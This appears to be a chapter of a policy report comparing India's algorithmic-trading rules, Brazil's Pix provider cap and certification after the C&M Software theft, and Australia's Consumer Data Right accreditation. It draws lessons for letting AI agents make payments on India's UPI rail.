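Since 1 April 2026, every Indian stockbroker has had to follow new rules on the automated trading programs that ordinary investors may use. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out the rules in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). Investors had long automated their trades with spreadsheet macros and brokers' APIs, but the regulations on this were unclear, according to the broker Zerodha's *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025).

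A broker must now get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm before offering it to customers. The exchange issues an identifier that goes on every order the algorithm places, which lets the exchange trace the orders and block them with a kill switch if the algorithm malfunctions. Exchanges also have to test algorithms in simulations and monitor the algorithms' behavior in the market.

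SEBI doesn't regulate the companies that sell algorithms. These companies must be on the exchange's approved list, and they act as agents of the broker. Only the broker handles investors' complaints.

The amount of scrutiny depends on who uses the program and how fast it trades. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs place more than 10 orders a second, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Below that rate, the orders carry a standard tag that marks them as automated. An investor may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Algorithms that companies sell need registration at any speed.

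The rules are stricter for a "black box" algorithm, whose logic the user can't see. Its seller must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the seller must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

Some of the evidence behind these approvals is weak. For example, a seller has to declare any cyber incidents from the previous three years, but NSE accepts a statement on the seller's letterhead without requiring an auditor.

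The threshold of 10 orders a second is also high. A program just below it could place more than 200,000 orders in a trading day of about six hours. The simulated crashes in Wang and Saxena's study happened with far fewer. Their 400 AI traders each made a decision every four minutes, or fewer than two decisions a second for the whole group. If 400 Indian investors each set up such a trader at home, every one of them would stay far below the threshold. The exchange would receive many orders with the standard tag, but the tag wouldn't show that they came from the same AI model.

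A simpler rule might help more in that case. NSE doesn't let algorithms place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Each order has to include the worst acceptable price, so it can't sell a share for less than that during a panic, although the algorithm can keep placing new orders at lower prices.

### Whether an adaptive agent could comply

Suppose a company sells a trading agent built on a large language model. Investors can't see its logic, so it counts as a black box. If the company retrains the model every night, it would apparently have to register a new algorithm every trading day, about 250 a year, each with its own research report. If the company instead freezes the model and the agent only reads each day's news, the logic arguably stays the same.

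An agent that keeps notes on its past trades is harder to classify. After three months it may trade differently, although nobody has changed the model or the code. SEBI doesn't say whether this is a change in logic. There is a good case for treating it as one, because the exchange's original tests become less informative as the notes accumulate.

Another difficulty is that many companies rent their models from an AI developer that runs them on its own computers, whereas NSE requires sellers' strategies to run on the broker's servers. A model with public weights could run there, and the broker could then also check that nobody had changed it.

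The rules are much lighter for investors who build their own agents. A reader of Zerodha's article asked whether an investor could change strategy 20 times a day for two years while learning. The rules seem to allow this below 10 orders a second, because the strategy doesn't need registration. In effect, they put little restriction on adaptive agents used by one family but make it hard to sell such agents to thousands of customers. This distinction is reasonable because a fault in a popular product does more damage, but it doesn't cover the case where thousands of investors build nearly identical agents.

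An exchange could allow adaptive products by approving the range within which an agent may change. The seller would register a list of shares, a maximum order size and a maximum daily loss, and the broker would enforce all three. The agent could learn freely within those limits, and the seller would need new approval to widen them. Investors would learn from the approval how much the agent could lose in a day, but little about how well it trades.

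The rules were due to start in August 2025, but brokers needed more time to prepare, so SEBI (2025) postponed them in stages and set interim deadlines. From 5 January 2026, brokers that had missed the deadlines couldn't sign up new retail customers for this kind of trading. This gave late brokers a reason to hurry without cutting off existing customers. The rules have covered all brokers for only eight months, which is too short to judge whether they reduce investors' losses.

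### The theft through C&M Software

Brazil made limits depend on certification after a large theft from its instant payment system, Pix. The central bank runs Pix, which handled almost 80 billion payments in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). Many small banks and payment companies connect to Pix through a technology provider, which carries messages between them and the central bank.

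C&M Software was one of these providers. Around the night of 30 June 2025, attackers used valid credentials to move money out of its client institutions' settlement accounts at the central bank. According to BTW Media's *Pix after hours*, police accused a C&M employee of selling credentials. The money belonged to the institutions, and their customers' balances were unaffected.

Eight institutions lost R$800 million (about $150 million), according to early estimates in LACNIC's *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025). One of them, BMP, told the police it had lost R$541 million. BTW Media found no final total in the public record.

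Access to Pix already depended on approval. The central bank had authorised C&M as a provider in 2020, and C&M Software (2026) says that it never received a notice of non-compliance in more than two decades. After the theft, C&M said that its software offered controls such as additional approvals and time limits, but that some clients hadn't switched them all on.

The central bank ordered institutions to disconnect from C&M's systems. It then let them resume only on working days between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., with lower risk settings and each client's express consent. Within two months, thieves had used stolen credentials against another provider, Sinqia. They took about R$710 million, mainly from HSBC and a company called Artta, according to American Banker's *Brazilian heist highlights real-time payment fraud concerns*.

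### A cap that a certificate can lift

On 5 September 2025, the central bank limited transfers to R$15,000 (about $2,775) for institutions that connect through a provider and for payment companies it hadn't yet authorised. The limit covers Pix and TED, an older type of bank transfer. The central settlement system automatically rejects any Pix payment above the limit, so a thief inside a provider's systems can't switch it off, as they might if the provider enforced it.

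At R$1 million per transfer, thieves could move R$800 million in 800 transfers. Under the R$15,000 cap, they would need at least 53,334. Software sending one transfer a second would take nearly 15 hours, but sending one a second from each of eight institutions would take under two hours.

The cap therefore doesn't prevent a large theft, but it makes one much easier to notice. Across all of Pix, 53,334 transfers would be about one in 4,000 of a day's payments. But at a small institution that normally sends a few hundred large transfers a night, they would stand out within minutes, though a person or program would have to be watching and able to stop them.

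Most people would never notice the R$15,000 limit, since 71 per cent of Pix payments in 2025 were for R$100 or less. It affects businesses more. Based on the central bank's figures, the average payment from one company to another is roughly R$5,000, so many invoices must exceed the limit. A bank that can't send those payments in one transfer may lose its business customers.

That gives the bank a strong reason to meet the conditions for lifting the cap. Demarest's *Central Bank Changes Regulations for Institutions and Information Technology Service Providers* (2025) sets out these conditions. The provider has to complete a new accreditation with the central bank. It needs insurance, a recognised security certificate, an annual outside audit and at least R$15 million in capital.

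The bank itself must also supply a report from an independent audit firm registered with the securities regulator. For Pix, the auditor has to confirm that the bank:

- doesn't share its private signing keys with the provider;
- checks that nobody has altered a payment before signing it;
- uses different digital certificates for testing and for real payments;
- uses different certificates for signing messages and for opening the connection.

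These are good examples of facts a payment rail can't check. The settlement system can verify a signature, but not whether the bank or its provider holds the key that produced it. If only the bank holds the key and checks each payment first, credentials stolen from the provider aren't enough to send money. The public evidence doesn't show which control failed at C&M, so we can't be sure these conditions would have prevented that theft.

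The central bank can lift the cap for up to 90 days while an institution completes the work. Institutions hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors an incentive to be lenient. But under Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB 547* (2026), the central bank can refuse a provider whose auditor doesn't follow the required procedures, or reopen an earlier approval.

### What the cap has changed so far

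Accreditation has been slow. In early 2026 the central bank extended the transition period from four months to eight and kept the cap in place until a provider finished, according to an Agência Brasil report republished by SB24Horas. The central bank's list as of 17 July 2026, described by BTW Media, named seven providers and showed none as having finished, more than ten months after the cap began. Three were going through accreditation and met the interim security rules, two were making adjustments and had no clients, and two were winding down.

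C&M Software was one of the two winding down. The central bank's list gives no reason. The company says it submitted all the required documents, then chose to leave the business because the new duties didn't fit its strategy as a software developer. It denies that any regulatory obstacle forced the decision.

Sinqia, now called Evertec, was among the three still in the process. But Evertec (2026) says it is gradually moving clients to software they run on their own premises, in response to the central bank's requirements. A bank that connects to Pix this way no longer depends on a provider's connection, so the cap on providers' clients presumably won't apply. The bank gains control of its keys, and a break-in at Evertec is less likely to reach every client at once. But a small bank may run payment software less securely than a specialist would, and the central bank won't learn whether it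 does by accrediting providers.

Later thefts suggest that criminals have also used routes the cap doesn't cover. In one, they broke into a supplier, Diletta, and took about R$26 million from a client of the payment company FictorPay. According to Particle News' *Vendor breach linked to FictorPay hits Brazil fintechs, losses approach R$40 million*, the money moved through Celcoin, which connects to Pix directly, so the cap didn't apply. The central bank noticed the unusual transfers and alerted Celcoin, which froze transactions.

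In March 2026, thieves took about $18 million from the settlement reserves of BTG Pactual, a large investment bank, according to The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack* (2026). The bank noticed the theft and suspended its own Pix service.

Both thefts were much smaller than the ones through C&M and Sinqia. The cap can't explain the smaller loss at Celcoin, and it probably didn't apply to BTG either, since large banks usually have their own connections. Quick detection may have mattered more. The cap may still have discouraged attacks through providers, but there have been too few thefts to tell.

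### Accreditation in Australia's Consumer Data Right

Australia's Consumer Data Right set its entry requirements before it had users. It lets customers tell their bank to send their data to another company, such as a lender or a budgeting app. The largest banks began sharing data in July 2020. At first, only companies accredited by the competition regulator could receive it. They had to show that their managers were fit and proper people, hold adequate insurance and, in most cases, obtain an independent report on their security.

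A 2024 Accenture review for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31 per cent of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. By then the banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the data-sharing system. Financial start-ups complained that accreditation cost too much for a small company with an untested product.

Accreditation is only part of the explanation. Most of the A$1.5 billion was spent on making the banks' data available, which the banks would have paid for however companies gained access. Customers also faced a clumsy consent process, and the system offered few services they couldn't get elsewhere. The banks that commissioned the review also had an interest in lighter obligations.

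Companies could also avoid accreditation through "screen scraping", in which the customer hands over a bank password and the company's software logs in as the customer. This is riskier for the customer. An uncertified shopping agent that uses a household's PIN would similarly get round NPCI's limits.

The government made entry easier. From October 2021, a company could receive data without accreditation as the representative of an accredited company, which is responsible for the representative's conduct. From February 2022, a company with an accredited sponsor could get a lower level of accreditation by assessing its own security instead of providing an independent report. In August 2024, the government announced a wider reset, with simpler consents and lower costs. These changes let small companies in, but they also mean that a company can hold a customer's data without having been independently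 examined.

India's account aggregators also restrict who can receive data, and an estimated 8 per cent of Indian adults use them. The two countries' figures measure different things, but India probably benefited from accepting any company that a financial regulator already supervises, which means a lender doesn't need a new certificate to join. Australia asked many companies to pass a new examination before they knew whether customers wanted the product.

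### Setting a limit to match the evidence

The Brazilian cap has two settings, but a rail operator could adjust a limit more finely to the evidence about each agent. Suppose NPCI will accept an average loss of at most *L* rupees per payment from an agent's ordinary mistakes. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment with probability *p*, and no payment can exceed *C*, the average loss is at most *pC*. After *n* clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so NPCI could set

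*C* = *L* / (3/*n*) = *nL*/3

If *L* is Rs 2, an agent with 300 clean tests could spend up to Rs 200 per payment, and one with 3,000 could spend up to Rs 2,000. After 30,000 clean tests, the formula would allow Rs 20,000.

Following the formula that far would be unwise because the tests measure ordinary mistakes, not attacks. One payment of Rs 20,000 from each of 100,000 hijacked agents would cost households Rs 2 billion. NPCI would still need to cap the combined spending of all copies of the agent, and it shouldn't raise that cap after more error-free tests unless those tests include realistic attacks.

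### Choices for a rail that admits agents

The table compares how the three systems handle the choices that NPCI would face.

| | Indian trading algorithms | Brazil's Pix | Australia's Consumer Data Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The exchange | The central bank, using auditors' reports | The competition regulator, using security reports |
| What others may do | Run their own programs below 10 orders a second | Send up to R$15,000 per transfer | Work under an accredited company |
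| What a change requires | Approval, or fresh registration for a black box | New digital certificates after a change of provider | Notice to the regulator if the change is material |
| How to stop a participant | A kill switch for each algorithm | Suspension of the connection | Suspension of accreditation |
| Who answers to customers | The broker | The bank or payment company | The accredited company |

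NPCI would be an awkward choice to decide which agents pass, because it promotes its own payment app and might one day promote its own agent. Brazil's system is better in this respect, since auditors gather the evidence and a public authority decides. The operator could also reduce assessors' incentive to please makers. Since makers can't use the rail without a report, the operator could require them to accept an assessor it picks at random, and it could collect the fee and receive the report directly.

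The operator can then check the certificate against what happens on the rail. If an assessor puts an agent's rate of unauthorised payments below 0.1 per cent and the agent makes a million payments a day, the operator should see fewer than 1,000 disputes a day from households. If it sees 3,000, the assessor may have made a mistake, the agent may have changed, or an attack may be under way. NPCI could lower the agent's cap that day and find out the cause afterwards. A low number of disputes is weaker evidence that the certificate is right, because households don't notice every wrong payment.

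#### Updates

If every update cancels a certificate, makers have a reason to delay security fixes. Suppose the maker of the grocery agent finds a security hole on Monday, and retesting the agent takes a week. The maker must either leave the hole open or fix it and cut off its customers until the tests are done. But if certificates stay valid after every update, the agent in use will soon differ from the one that was tested.

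A lower limit during testing would avoid both problems. NPCI could let the updated agent spend Rs 500 a week, enough for milk and rice, until it passed. The maker could also give the update to 1 per cent of households first. With 100,000 users and a cap of Rs 2,000 each, the maximum at risk in the first week would fall from Rs 200 million to Rs 2 million, as long as the allowance didn't renew during that week.

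Some changes justify stopping access completely. BTW Media's account of Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe SPI 003/2026* (2026) explains that a Pix institution must obtain new digital certificates and revoke the old ones when it changes its provider or its way of connecting. Otherwise the former provider might still be able to send payments. An agent should likewise get new keys when its maker changes owners or moves it to another company's servers.

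#### Suspension and removal

An operator needs to be able to suspend access within minutes, but permanent removal can wait for a hearing. In Brazil, the central bank can cut a provider's connection immediately after a serious incident, but must notify the provider and give it time to respond before withdrawing accreditation. A participant that the bank expels from Pix as a penalty must now wait 60 months to reapply, up from 12.

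Even a justified suspension hurts customers who did nothing wrong. C&M reportedly served about two dozen small institutions, and when the central bank disconnected them they couldn't simply switch to another provider. A household whose grocery agent was suspended could still pay with its PIN. A shop that relied on an agent for hundreds of orders a day would find it much harder to pay manually, so it would need a second agent or staff who could take over.

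#### Losses

A certificate doesn't compensate anyone for losses. Brazil requires a provider to hold R$15 million in capital, which is less than 2 per cent of the estimated C&M loss. Banco Central do Brasil can demand more capital from larger providers, and its *Instrução Normativa BCB 718* (2026) sets minimum insurance cover.

For agents, the operator could tie the required insurance to the possible loss. A maker with 100,000 users and a weekly cap of Rs 2,000 per user would need insurance for at least Rs 200 million. Doubling either the number of users or the cap would double the insurance required. Because the insurer's own money would be at stake, it would have a reason to examine the agent carefully, although it might refuse to cover an attack that hit every copy at once.

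India's trading rules instead make the broker responsible for handling complaints about the algorithms it offers. The equivalent on UPI would be the bank that connects the agent. The household would know whom to complain to, and the bank could refuse agents it didn't trust. But if the bank also had to pay for losses, it might accept agents only from the largest makers, regardless of certification.

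#### Small makers

Assessment has a large fixed cost, which makers with many users can more easily afford. If it costs Rs 5 million a year, a maker with a million users pays Rs 5 per user, while one with 1,000 users pays Rs 5,000 per user, or two and a half weeks' grocery budget.

Exemptions for large groups can widen the gap. Brazil's rules for providers exempt those that serve only companies in their own group, and Bloomberg Government's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025) reports that Nubank's parent company and Mercado Pago escaped the cap because they already controlled authorised subsidiaries. Both exceptions had sound reasons, but smaller competitors bore costs that these groups avoided.

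A tighter limit burdens a new maker much less than a ban. If an uncertified agent had 1,000 users, each with a weekly cap of Rs 500, it could lose at most Rs 500,000 in a week, unless the allowance renewed in between. NPCI might accept that risk and require a full assessment only when the possible loss reached, say, Rs 10 million. It would have to add up the exposure of all the small products built on the same model. Otherwise, a hundred makers with 1,000 users each could together put Rs 50 million at risk even though no one had tested the model they shared.
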